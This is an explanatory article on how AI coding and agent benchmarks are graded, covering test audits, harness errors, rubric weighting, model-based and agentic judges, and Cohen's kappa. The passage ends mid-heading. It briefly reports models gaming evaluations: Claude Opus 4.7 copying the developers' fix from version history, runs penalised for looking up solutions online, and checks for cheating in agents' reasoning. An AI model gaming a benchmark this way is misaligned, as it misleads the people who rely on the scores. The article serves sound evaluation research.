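In May 2026, Datacurve, a company that builds training data for coding models, published an audit of SWE-Bench Pro while launching DeepSWE, a rival benchmark of 113 tasks that engineers wrote from scratch. According to VentureBeat, the company drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and had 10 model configurations attempt each task three times. A language model then judged whether each patch had solved the problem. By its judgement, SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected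 correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE's tests.

The random sample improves on OpenAI's audits, and it includes both passes and failures. The weak point is the judge, because any mistake it makes is counted as a mistake by the tests. Shi's *DeepSWE* (2026), the write-up of a talk by a Datacurve engineer, notes that the company's later technical report describes the result as disagreement between the tests and the judge, which is not the same as an error rate.

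VentureBeat also added the two percentages and wrote of a "32% error rate". This is legitimate only if both are percentages of all the attempts. In statistics, however, a false-positive rate is usually the share of *wrong* solutions that a test accepts, and a false-negative rate is the share of *correct* solutions that it rejects. If Datacurve's figures are of this kind and a fraction *q* of all attempts were correct, the share of wrong verdicts is

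0.24*q* + 0.085(1 − *q*).

If half the attempts are correct, the overall rate of wrong verdicts is about 16%, and it can never exceed 24%. VentureBeat's wording fits both readings, since it also describes wrong verdicts on "roughly one-third of the trials". The short statement on Datacurve's website gives the figures as 8% and 25%, with no indication of what they are percentages of. The two rates are informative separately, but the 32% figure is not reliable enough to quote.

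Datacurve's review also found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied the developers' fix from the project's version history in more than 12% of its SWE-Bench Pro attempts. Copying is another way to pass a task with over-strict tests, because the developers' fix uses the exact names the tests expect.

Datacurve benefits if SWE-Bench Pro looks unreliable and DeepSWE does not, so checks by outsiders are valuable. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran each of the 113 reference solutions against its own tests, which took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar. Four failed, and they failed again when Kim reran each one alone. The reasons remain unknown. In Kim's first run, all 113 had failed because Kim's machine was missing a software plugin.

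Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPATCHTEST*, provide some indirect evidence that DeepSWE's tests are sound. They needed tasks with sound tests, so they screened DeepSWE and SWE-Bench Pro with a language model and reviewed the results by hand. They also removed tasks that were too easy for their purpose. They kept 110 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks, so at most three can have failed the screening for quality. They kept only 342 of the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, but they removed some of the others for being too easy, not for having bad tests.

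### Patches that maintainers would not merge

A project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, may reject a patch that passes every test. In March 2026, METR published a study in which four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the official tests. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and covered 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks from the projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. METR asked the maintainers to review the patches as they normally would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

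Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. On average, the models' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below their test score before this adjustment and still 24.2 points below after it. These gaps imply an average test score of about 58% and an average acceptance rate of about 23% before the adjustment and 33% after.

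The adjustment is based on only 47 patches, so the maintainers' true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%, which would put the gap between roughly 16 and 29 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. The direction of the result seems solid, but its exact size seems uncertain.

Only part of the gap consists of false passes. Maintainers rejected some patches because the patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code, and those are clearly false passes. But they rejected other patches that worked because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which SWE-bench's tests were not meant to measure. METR also points out that the models had a single try, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, so the study does not show that the models could not write acceptable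 patches.

The choice of grading standard can greatly change an estimate of a model's ability. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 50 minutes when the official tests determined success and about 8 minutes when the maintainers' decisions did.

### Why METR found few false fails and OpenAI many

In its main analysis, METR assumes that maintainers would have rejected any patch that failed the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches from 27 tasks, and they approved a failing patch on one task (3.7%). OpenAI audited tasks from the same benchmark and found that more than half had faults that could cause correct work to be rejected.

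| Audit | What the auditors examined | Who decided what was correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Passing patches on SWE-bench Lite and Verified | GPT-4o's extra tests, then two researchers | 345 false passes |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 tasks, chosen because o3 often failed them | At least six engineers per task | 59.4% of the 138 tasks faulty |
| OpenAI, SWE-Bench Pro | 286 of 731 tasks, chosen by an automated filter | AI agents and a researcher, or five engineers per task | 27.4% or 34.1% of the 731 tasks broken |
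| Datacurve, as reported by VentureBeat | Attempts at 30 random tasks per benchmark | A language model | 8.5% false passes and 24% false fails on SWE-Bench Pro, denominator unclear |
| METR, passes | 265 passing patches from a sample of 95 tasks | Four maintainers | Merge rate 24 points below test score |
| METR, failures | 31 failing patches on 27 tasks, not a random sample | Maintainers | A false fail on 1 of 27 tasks |

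METR's small sample accounts for only part of the difference. One case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%, still far below 59.4%.

How each group chose its cases probably matters more. Many patches fail because they are wrong, especially those from weaker models. When a strong model fails a task in all of 64 runs, a fault in the task becomes a more likely explanation. METR's failing patches came from a pilot and a later check, and from only three projects, so they could not have included patches for the pylint or sympy tasks, for instance.

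Another difference is that OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct solution, while METR counted tasks whose tests had rejected a patch that a maintainer wanted. A faulty test doesn't cause a false fail if the patch is wrong anyway or happens to use the name the test requires.

Finally, the maintainers applied a stricter standard than OpenAI's engineers. They rejected about a third of the human patches, so they would also have rejected some failing AI patches that fixed the problem as described. OpenAI would count those as false fails, while METR counts them as correct rejections. The two results are therefore compatible. Wrongly rejected patches may also be a small share of a weak model's many failures but a large share of a strong model's few.

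### Attempts that never reached the grader

A verdict can be wrong even when the tests are sound, as with the misread Django log. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) took the grading rules as given and checked whether the surrounding software had applied them. He examined the published records of τ²-bench's own leaderboard and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project that runs many agents through shared software. He could replay the agents' saved actions, so he did not need to run any agent again.

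HAL tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two kinds of agent software. Tool-Calling was written for the benchmark, and the Generalist was built for any task. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist scored 13 percentage points lower than Tool-Calling. The gap seemed to come from the Generalist's general-purpose design.

τ-bench calculates a score only when a conversation formally ends, which happens when the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist usually sent one closing message and exited before a stop signal could arrive. In these cases, the grader never ran and the harness stored a zero. This left 49% of the Generalist's attempts ungraded, compared with 2% for Tool-Calling.

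When Liu graded the missing attempts by the benchmark's own rule, the Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, matching Tool-Calling's. Most of the new passes came from tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing, but Tool-Calling had already benefited from those tasks. On tasks that required a change to the database, the Generalist's rate rose from 28% to 33%. All 23 newly passing attempts on these tasks contained the required change, but the harness had recorded them as failures.

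After the correction, the Generalist still trailed for seven of the nine models, down from eight, though several of the remaining gaps are too small to be conclusive.

A second error let Liu tell which attempts HAL had graded. To work out the correct final database, τ-bench replays the reference solution through the same function that carries out the agent's actions. The function adds each action to a list, and HAL stored the whole list as the agent's work. The replayed actions appear in 68% of the 2,334 public airline records. In 58 records, the agent had called no tools, yet the record shows the complete correct sequence of actions.

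This did not change any scores, but it could mislead anyone who uses the records to audit the scores or train a model. The grader's actions sometimes sit in the middle of a record, so cutting off the end does not always remove them. Liu's first analysis overlooked 73 Generalist attempts for this reason, and he later published a correction.

HAL's cost figures also had errors because the software logged some model calls twice. One run that cost $74.99 appears on the leaderboard at $149.98. HAL's maintainers confirmed all three errors within five weeks and added warnings to the leaderboard, but didn't correct the stored numbers.

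### Re-grading old attempts with new code

Benchmark developers sometimes fix their graders, so a leaderboard may mix scores from several versions. Re-grading means running the new version on saved attempts so that old and new results are comparable. Liu tried this with four versions of τ²-bench's grader and found that re-grading can itself introduce errors.

The banking tasks received the most careful update. The developers announced that scores from before and after it were not comparable, and published both sets. None of the passes that Liu re-graded became a fail. Even so, the update reversed the order of 4 of the 136 pairs among the 17 entries, and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Correctly repairing a grader can change a ranking because the grader's errors lower some agents' scores more than others.

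An earlier update had substantially changed the success criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. The list of changes included the repairs but no warning that scores were no longer comparable with earlier ones. When Liu re-graded 800 older attempts, 77 verdicts changed, some to pass and others to fail. Models' scores fell by up to 7 percentage points or rose by up to 2.5, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

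The telecom tasks produced the largest change, but it was entirely due to a fault in the re-grading program. Some attempts came from a "solo" mode, and replaying them requires tools that normally belong to the customer. The program identified this mode by checking for one agent name. Four files had a slightly different name, so the program rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. Each replayed action that needed one of these tools returned a "not found" message, but the program only printed warnings and continued. The scores in these files fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 99% to 17%. A fall that large is suspicious, but the same fault in a few attempts per file could easily have gone unnoticed.

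### How to run an audit

An auditor's own tests can be wrong too. Lu and colleagues had 12 coding agents write tests for 619 tasks and ran these tests on 82,579 patches that the official tests had already judged. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 89% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50% of the correct ones. Some of these apparent mistakes may not be mistakes, because the official tests can also be wrong. In one task, about a web server's address settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's tests required an error message when a setting was empty, although neither the issue nor the official tests required one. Zhang and colleagues also found that generated checks erred mainly by rejecting correct results, while official checks tended to err by accepting wrong ones. Without UTBoost's manual review, many of its "false passes" might have been correct patches that failed a bad new test.

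A sound procedure would borrow from several of these audits:

1. **Test the harness first.** Run the reference solutions, and suspect the audit's own set-up if everything fails. Count the attempts that never reached the grader separately from the failures, and check that the records distinguish the agent's actions from the grader's.
2. **Sample passes and failures separately, at random.** Looking only at hard or suspicious tasks is an efficient way to find faults, but it cannot give an error rate for the benchmark.
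3. **Fix the standard before the review begins.** Reviewers should decide whether an attempt did what the instructions asked, and record complaints about style separately. They should not know which agent they are judging. Some known good solutions among the attempts will show how often the reviewers themselves reject correct work.
4. **Let models find suspicious cases and people decide them.** For every disagreement, a person should check whether the instructions really contain the requirement that the attempt failed.
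5. **Re-grade all the saved attempts after a repair.** Run the old and new graders on the same attempts and read through the verdicts that changed. If many replayed actions return different results from the original ones, the program should stop instead of printing a score.
6. **Calculate a second score without the broken tasks.** Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, asks leaderboards to publish one alongside the results of their audits.

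The auditor should count how many tasks got a wrong verdict, because a low error rate on individual checklist items can produce a higher error rate on whole tasks. In the desktop tasks of *OpenComputer*, for example, the automated check agreed with people on 97.3% of checklist items but only 94% of tasks.

Separate samples of passes and failures also make it possible to correct the score. Suppose a check has passed 600 of 1,000 attempts and failed 400, and reviewers examine 100 of each. They find that 8 of the passes and 20 of the failures were wrong. Scaled up, that is 48 false passes and 80 false fails, so the corrected number of successes is

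600 − 48 + 80 = 632.

The success rate rises only from 60% to about 63% because the two kinds of error partly cancel out. But 128 of the 1,000 verdicts are wrong, which matters a good deal if the developer wants to know which attempts succeeded or to use the verdicts in training. The rate of false fails also depends on the denominator, since they make up 20% of the fail verdicts, 12.7% of the correct attempts and 8% of all attempts.

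Samples of this size leave considerable uncertainty. If 20 of 100 reviewed failures are errors, the true share could plausibly be between 13% and 29%, or about 50 to 117 false fails among the 400. An auditor would have to review far more attempts to separate two agents that are a point or two apart.

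## Building a grader from a language model

Test suites cannot detect the style problems that METR's maintainers objected to or assess whether a report is clear, so developers use a language model for both. Developers must decide what the model returns, what standard it applies and how much of the attempt it reads.

### What the grader returns

A grader's simplest output is a pass or a fail. *Model Grading*, a guide to the graders in the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, Inspect, describes a typical set-up. The grader receives the question, the agent's answer and a criterion, such as "The answer should name Paris as the capital of France". It reasons in writing and ends with a C for correct or an I for incorrect, which the software extracts. Developers can allow a third grade, worth 0.5, for answers that come close. They should also name a grading model, because Inspect otherwise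 uses the model under test to grade its own answers.

A numeric score can register smaller differences than pass or fail, and OpenAI recommends gradual scores for training. The numbers need definitions, because otherwise a grader has no basis for choosing 0.6 over 0.7. OpenAI's sample prompt gives 1 for an exact match with the reference answer, 0.5 for a similar meaning and 0 for anything else.

Sometimes the grader's reply contains no readable grade. OpenAI's software then records a zero, which counts the grader's malfunction as a failure by the agent. HAL's software similarly counted attempts that never reached the grader as failures. Inspect marks the attempt as unscored and leaves it out of the average. That is fairer, but it inflates the agent's average if the grader malfunctions mostly on long, difficult attempts.

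A grader can also compare two results and pick the better one. GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025, uses this method because its tasks call for professional work, such as legal briefs and slide decks, that has no single correct version. An experienced professional writes each task and supplies a finished piece of work. The agent receives the same request and files. Another expert in the occupation then compares the two unlabeled results and picks the better one or calls a tie. OpenAI also built a model-based grader that predicts the experts' choices. It is faster and cheaper, but OpenAI considered it less reliable than the experts and did not use it to replace them.

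Comparisons only produce a ranking, so one brief still wins even if both rely on a repealed law. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, adds that comparison is of little use when there is no second result or when the developer needs a finer scale.

A rubric shows where an attempt lost points. PaperBench, which Starace and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, uses very detailed rubrics to grade agents that try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. The rubrics, written with help from the papers' authors, contain 8,316 individually marked items. Each rubric is a tree that starts with the reproduction of the whole paper and branches into the paper's main contributions, then into smaller and smaller requirements. The items at the ends of the branches are specific enough to pass or fail. An item may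 concern whether the code implements a method, whether the code ran, or whether the results match the paper's.

To grade an attempt, the harness first runs the agent's code on a fresh machine. A language model then marks each end item in a separate call, and each branch's score is the weighted average of the items directly below it. If a branch carries 40% of the total weight and an item carries a quarter of that branch's weight, the item is worth 10% of the final score. An agent can therefore earn a fair amount with plausible code that produces none of the paper's results. The score is a reasonable measure of progress, but it is poor at showing whether the agent reproduced the paper.

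### Weights and required criteria

Suppose an agent writes a report on a department's spending. The rubric gives 5 points for a correct total, 3 for cited sources and 2 for the right format. If *c*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 when the report meets criterion *i* and 0 when it doesn't, and *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the weight, the score is

*S* = Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>*c*<sub>*i*</sub> / Σ *w*<sub>*i*</sub>.

A report that is tidy and well sourced but has the wrong total gets a score of (0 + 3 + 2)/10 = 0.5. A report with the right total, no sources and a messy layout also gets 0.5, although most departments would much prefer the second report.

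Giving the total more weight is a clumsy solution. For a report with the wrong total to score no more than 0.1, the total would need a weight of 45, because 5/(45 + 5) = 0.1. Sources would then be worth 6% of the score and format 4%, so a sourced report would score only slightly higher than an unsourced one.

It is better to make the total a required criterion by multiplying the whole score by its mark:

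*S*<sub>required</sub> = *c*<sub>total</sub> × *S*.

| Report | Weighted score | Score with the total required |
|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right total and sources, wrong format | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Right total only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong total, everything else right | 0.5 | 0 |

A pass mark on the weighted score can have the same effect, but it may stop working when someone adds a criterion. Any pass mark above 0.5 would fail the report with the wrong total. If someone later adds a 5-point criterion for clear writing, the same report could score 10/15, or 0.67, and might pass.

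A combined grader in OpenAI's guide is a small example of the problem. It checks a name and an email address, and OpenAI explains that the email must be exactly right while the name may contain a misspelling. But the grader averages the two marks, so a perfect name with the wrong email scores 0.5. The formula email × (1 + name)/2 would give that answer zero and leave answers with the right email between 0.5 and 1.

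A grader's mistake changes the score more when the criterion is required. If the grader wrongly rejects a correct total 4% of the time, a perfect report loses 0.02 on average under the weighted score and 0.04 when the total is required. Developers should therefore check required criteria with code where they can. Code can easily compare a total with the right figure, which leaves the model to judge whether the sources are adequate.

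### FrontierCode's blocking criteria

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around required criteria. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes its 150 tasks, which come from 36 open-source projects. The projects' maintainers wrote the criteria and spent more than 40 hours on each task. They classed a criterion as a blocker if they would refuse to merge a patch that failed it. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets.

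The grading combines code with language models. The harness runs the maintainers' tests and the project's build and style checks. It also runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail, since a test that passes there cannot detect the bug. Another check limits which files the agent may change and how much. A language model assesses the patch for qualities such as readability.

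For open-ended tasks, a model also adapts the tests to the function names and error messages that the agent chose. This could have allowed correct solutions to the pylint task to pass, since its tests required a function that was not in the instructions. But a model that rewrites tests might remove the part that would have caught a real error, and Lu and colleagues at Cognition give no error rate for this step.

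One task shows how severe a blocker can be. The agent had to add a function called `LOG_WARNING` to a C++ project and use it for every warning. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The user would see the same text either way, but a blocker requires the whole message to go through the function, so the patch scores zero. The maintainer's requirement is sensible, because a later change to `LOG_WARNING` could otherwise affect only the first line. It is less clear that the patch should get the same score as one that doesn't compile. METR also found that maintainers are inconsistent, so another reviewer might well have accepted the patch.

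Cognition tests each rubric before using it. The rubric's author writes a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution and tries to make it pass, then writes a correct solution that differs from the reference and should pass. Devin also looks for ways to cheat. The author then writes four solutions meant to earn different scores between 0 and 100%, to check that the weights separate better work from worse. Lu and colleagues report an 81% reduction in errors, but they describe it in two ways. In one place it means fewer false passes than SWE-Bench Pro, and in another it means fewer false passes and false failures than other leading benchmarks. The tasks are private, so outsiders cannot check either claim.

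Cognition has since revised the benchmark twice. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, runs in version 1.1 score zero if Cognition flags them for unfair internet use, such as consulting a page that contains the solution. This rule acts as another blocker, but a grader that reads only the patch cannot apply it because it concerns the agent's conduct.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced the current version in October, with 43% more blocking criteria and more emphasis on thoroughness. Thoroughness here means meeting requirements that an agent should infer from the instructions and the existing code. For example, if the instructions report a bug in one place and the same bug exists in parallel code, the agent should fix both.

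This goes against the usual advice that instructions should state everything the check requires. Cognition argues that users write short, informal requests and increasingly expect agents to work out the rest. That is fair to test, and the bug in the parallel code is a convincing example. The `LOG_WARNING` rule is less convincing, because an agent could understand the request and still choose differently from the maintainer.

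Scores on version 2.0 are much lower. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5%, and Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth of the eight models Cognition compared. The stricter criteria may explain part of this, but the tasks also became larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines on average. If Cognition also published the weighted scores before applying the blockers, readers could see how much the blockers lowered each model's score.

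### Who writes the standard

A **reference answer** is the easiest standard to apply when a task has one correct result, because the grader only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. The reference itself may need correcting. In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the fix that the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. Cognition's reviews often found subtle edge cases in the merged fixes, and in one case an auditing agent found a security vulnerability.

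**Expert-written criteria** suit tasks with many good results. Anthropic considers a task well written if two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and warns that vague rubrics produce inconsistent grades. For example, graders can easily check whether "the report covers all four regions named in the request", but are likely to disagree about whether "the report is thorough". When developers test for a general behaviour, one criterion may be enough for every attempt. UK AISI gives the example of testing whether a model corrects a user's false belief or agrees with it.

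**Criteria written by a model** take far less than 40 hours of a maintainer's time, and the model can tailor them to each attempt. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called DREAM that prepares a separate set of fact checks for each research report before marking it. The survey warns that a flawed rubric constrains every judgement that depends on it.

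In the RAND study, two methods that used a model to expand a rubric were less accurate than giving the grading model the original rubric. In one, a model rewrote the rubric with more detailed rules and examples. In the other, OpenAI's o4-mini broke the rubric into a tree of smaller criteria, and an algorithm adjusted the weights using 85 artificial examples. The artificial examples may partly explain the lower accuracy, so the result does not rule out model-written criteria. A developer who uses such criteria should at least have an expert read them first.

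### What the grader gets to see

The right evidence depends on the criterion. For the spending report, a developer could choose among four kinds:

| Evidence | What the grader can establish | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The final report | Format, the presence of sources, and whether the total matches a reference | Whether the agent opened the sources it cites |
| The whole transcript | Which files the agent opened, what they contained and how it reached the total | Changes that no tool output shows |
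| The transcript without the agent's reasoning | The same actions and tool results | Whether the agent knew that the total was wrong |
| Live access to the files and sources | Whether the figures add up and the sources support the claims | Anything the grader doesn't think to check |

By default, Inspect shows the grader only the original request and the final answer. Developers can also include the full conversation, or write a function that selects parts of it, for instance to leave out the agent's reasoning.

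The argument for leaving out the agent's reasoning is that a confident explanation can mislead the grader. Tool calls and their results are better evidence of what happened. But the reasoning sometimes contains evidence that exists nowhere else. For example, GPT-5.2's reasoning on the Django task showed that the model remembered a parameter from a later version of the software. A sensible arrangement is to grade success without the reasoning and have a separate grader check the reasoning for signs of cheating.

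A grader can check some criteria with very little of the transcript. To judge whether a support agent based its answer on company policy, for example, it needs only the answer and the policy text that the agent retrieved. PaperBench's grader selects the files most relevant to each criterion before marking it. This keeps the input short, but the grader can reach a wrong verdict if the decisive file is left out.

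The model-based grader in *OpenComputer* did worse than code mainly because its view was also too narrow. A stronger model would still have had to guess about anything outside that view.

### "Cannot tell", separate calls and panels

Anthropic recommends letting the grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, so that it does not invent a finding. The harness needs a rule for counting these answers. Suppose a grader passes 600 attempts, fails 300 and answers "Unknown" on 100. The success rate is 60% if the unknowns count as failures and about 67% if the harness leaves them out. If the other verdicts are right, the true rate is between 60% and 70%. A developer should publish the number of unknowns along with the rate, and it makes sense to have a person review those attempts when the doubt concerns a required criterion.

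Anthropic also suggests marking each dimension of a rubric in a separate call, as PaperBench does. This should prevent a good impression on one criterion from influencing the next. The RAND study provides evidence against doing this by default. Dev and colleagues compared five methods on work that experts had already graded, including 235 school essays, 48 biology answers and records of agents trying to order DNA online. The most accurate method put the whole rubric into one prompt and asked for the grade in one call. Marking items in separate calls had no consistent advantage, although it may help with small models or long lists of criteria.

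In the study's headline result, the single-rubric method reduced the average grading error by 9 to 25 percentage points. This overstates the method's value, because the baseline graders used the same kind of prompt with weaker or specially tuned models. The comparison among the five methods is more informative, but the ranking may be different for current graders because none of the models used (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the "mini" versions of both, and Claude 3.5 Haiku) was a reasoning model.

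Grading each criterion in a separate call also costs more. With 20 criteria and a 50,000-token transcript, the model processes a million tokens instead of 50,000, though providers may charge less for repeated text. A single call is therefore the better starting point, and a developer can switch to separate calls if they produce grades closer to human grades on that task.

A panel uses several models to grade the same attempt. In Inspect, each model votes independently, and a grade wins only if more than half the panel chose it. If a model's reply contains no readable grade, its vote isn't counted, but the number of votes needed stays the same. With partial credit switched on, three graders could return three different grades, in which case Inspect would leave the attempt unscored.

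If each of three graders is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.9<sup>3</sup> + 3 × 0.9<sup>2</sup> × 0.1 = 0.972.

Real graders often make the same mistakes, especially if they all read the same incomplete evidence. If all three always err together, the panel is right only 90% of the time, the same as a single grader, and costs three times as much. Three models from different developers are a better choice than three copies of one model.

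Some panels discuss the case before deciding. One grader's objection can expose an assumption the others missed, but You et al. warn that a group can also settle on a wrong answer and suppress useful evidence from a minority. Keeping the original votes would let an auditor see whether the discussion improved the verdict.

### Graders that are agents themselves

An ordinary model-based grader works only with the material it receives. You and colleagues write this as

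*ŷ* = *J*(*x*, *C*),

where *x* is the work to be graded, *C* is the supplied context, such as a rubric and a reference answer, and *ŷ* is the verdict. An agentic judge gathers further evidence before it decides. At step *t* it has a record *s*<sub>*t*</sub> of what it knows so far, takes an action *a*<sub>*t*</sub> and receives a result *o*<sub>*t*</sub>. It then updates the record:

*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *u*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>, *o*<sub>*t*</sub>).

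After the last step, *T*, it derives the verdict *ŷ* = *g*(*s*<sub>*T*</sub>).

For the spending report, *s*<sub>0</sub> would contain the report and the rubric. The judge might open the department's spreadsheet, add up the payments with a few lines of code and find that the report's total is too low by the amount of one invoice. It could then open each cited page and check whether it supports the claim. It would use these results to mark the rubric.

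The sequence of checks can be fixed in advance, or the judge can choose each check based on the result of the last one. CodeVisionary, which grades software, follows a plan that covers running the program, analysing its code and inspecting its user interface. Other judges search for evidence only when the material they have is too weak. Among 34 tool-using judges that You and colleagues classified, the most common tools were for running code and searching. A panel that only votes does not meet their definition, because no member uses the result of another check.

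Their survey also compares five agentic judges with three simpler ones that reason in writing but do not use tools. Each benchmark consists mostly or entirely of pairs of responses, and the judge has to choose the better one. The figures are overall scores in percent:

| Benchmark | TIR-Judge (agentic) | The other four agentic judges | The three simpler judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 89.1 | 52.0–87.6 | 80.1–86.0 |
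| RM-Bench | 83.7 | 50.2–66.9 | 70.4–73.9 |
| JudgeBench | 66.7 | 44.8–51.9 | 64.6–67.7 |

The gains were uneven. TIR-Judge, which can run code while it reasons, was clearly the best on RM-Bench, but the other four agentic judges scored below all three simpler judges on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench. TIR-Judge had no general advantage in mathematics, where running code ought to help. It scored 71.8% on JudgeBench's mathematics questions, while two of the simpler judges scored 82.1% and 83.2%.

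We can learn little from these results about grading agents' attempts. The judges only compared fixed responses, with no database to query or file to open. Most of the models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters. The simpler judges were specially trained for this kind of comparison, whereas two of the agentic systems ran on a general-purpose model. The survey also combines published scores with new runs. You and colleagues conclude that the field needs benchmarks that test how well judges find evidence.

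Gathering the extra evidence can take much more computation and time. Suppose a judge makes 20 checks on a 50,000-token transcript, rereads everything before each one and adds 1,000 tokens of results each time. It processes about 1.19 million tokens, nearly 24 times as many as a grader that reads the transcript once. At Advani's figure of about four seconds per call, the judge would take 80 seconds instead of four, plus the time its tools need. That may be acceptable for a benchmark of 100 tasks, but it is a serious obstacle in training, where the model may make thousands of attempts and training has to wait for the grades.

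More checks also create more opportunities for error. A judge can investigate the wrong claim or misread a tool's output, and its verdict will still look well supported. The original *Agent-as-a-Judge* system could store findings for later steps, but tests suggested this helped little and might spread mistakes. You et al. recommend a quick assessment first, with further checks only where the evidence is weak. For the spending report, that could mean recalculating the total every time and opening the cited pages only when a figure looks doubtful.

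A judge with live access can also change the environment it is inspecting, for example by submitting a form to test whether a website works. It should therefore work on a copy of the final environment, and the harness should save the original before grading begins.

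## Measuring how often a model-based grader is wrong

To learn how often a model-based grader is wrong, a developer has to compare its verdicts with more reliable ones. Dev and colleagues at RAND urge benchmark developers to check a grader against domain experts before using it.

### Collecting expert verdicts

The developer starts by drawing a sample of real attempts, which should cover many tasks, several agents and a range of difficulty, because a grader that is accurate on one agent's short transcripts may do badly on another's long ones. Experts then label each attempt as a success or a failure without seeing the grader's verdict, which might sway them. At least two experts should label each attempt independently. The developer measures how often they agree, and then the experts discuss the disputed cases and settle on a final label for each.

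Experts also need access to the outcome of a task to find out whether the grader's verdicts are right. In *ProMemAgent* (2026), which tests assistants that offer help without being asked, the annotators received the same inputs as the grader. This is a fair test of whether the model interprets the evidence as a person would, but it cannot reveal errors caused by missing evidence. For example, if neither the expert nor the grader can open the database, both may accept a booking that never happened.

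Developers usually adjust a grader's prompt until its verdicts agree with the labels they have, so they need new labels for the final test. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes such a test for graders that decide whether an agent lied. Two annotators labelled 30 items for developing the grading prompt and another 30 after the prompt was final. A model qualified as a grader only if, on both sets, it met a limit for overall agreement with the annotators and made at most 15% accusations of lying that they rejected. Only GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 qualified.

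Once the developer has the labels, they can calculate two error rates. The false-pass rate is the share of failed attempts that the grader passes, and the false-fail rate is the share of successful attempts that it fails. The calculation has to account for how the developer chose the sample. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long data-analysis tasks, reports a blind audit of 450 answers, spread evenly over six subject areas and five models. The grader had passed half of these answers and failed the other half. The human reviewers agreed with 93.1% of the verdicts and found 22 false passes and 9 false fails.

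In that sample, the grader passed 22 of 238 wrong answers (9.2%) and failed 9 of 212 right ones (4.2%). Because the sample had equal numbers of passes and fails, those would be the grader's true error rates only if it passed half of all answers. If it passed 20% instead, then of every 1,000 answers it would pass 200, of which about 20 would be wrong, and fail 800, of which 32 would be right. The false-pass rate would be about 2.5% and the false-fail rate about 15%, so the grader would be more likely to fail a right answer than to pass a wrong one, the opposite of what the raw sample suggests. Sampling equal numbers of passes and fails is still a good way to find both kinds of error, provided the developer then weights the results by the grader's overall pass rate.

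### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of a grader's accuracy is the percentage of attempts on which it agrees with the experts. This percentage is misleading when one verdict is much more common. If 90% of attempts fail, a grader that fails every attempt agrees with the experts 90% of the time, even though it never recognises a success.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance. If *A* is the observed agreement and *E* is the agreement expected by chance,

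κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*).

*E* depends on the share *g* of attempts that the grader passes and the share *h* that the experts pass. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both pass an attempt with probability *gh* and both fail it with probability (1 − *g*)(1 − *h*). *E* is the sum of these two probabilities. For the grader that fails everything, *g* = 0 and *h* = 0.1, so *E* = 0 + 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. The observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1.

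Raw agreement and kappa sometimes differ widely in practice. *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026) compares two model-based graders that looked for the causes of failures in 360 runs. The graders agreed 80% of the time on whether faulty reasoning was to blame, but kappa was only 0.17, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 76% agreement. For another label, kappa between the two human annotators was undefined because neither used the label in the 12 runs they checked. Chance agreement was therefore 100%, and the formula divides zero by zero.

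However, kappa depends on the share of attempts that succeed. A grader with a 5% false-pass rate and a 5% false-fail rate has a kappa of 0.90 if half the attempts succeed, but 0.63 if only 5% do. Kappas from benchmarks of different difficulty are therefore hard to compare. Kappa also treats the two kinds of error alike, so a developer should publish both error rates next to it.

### Why published figures range from 66% to 96%

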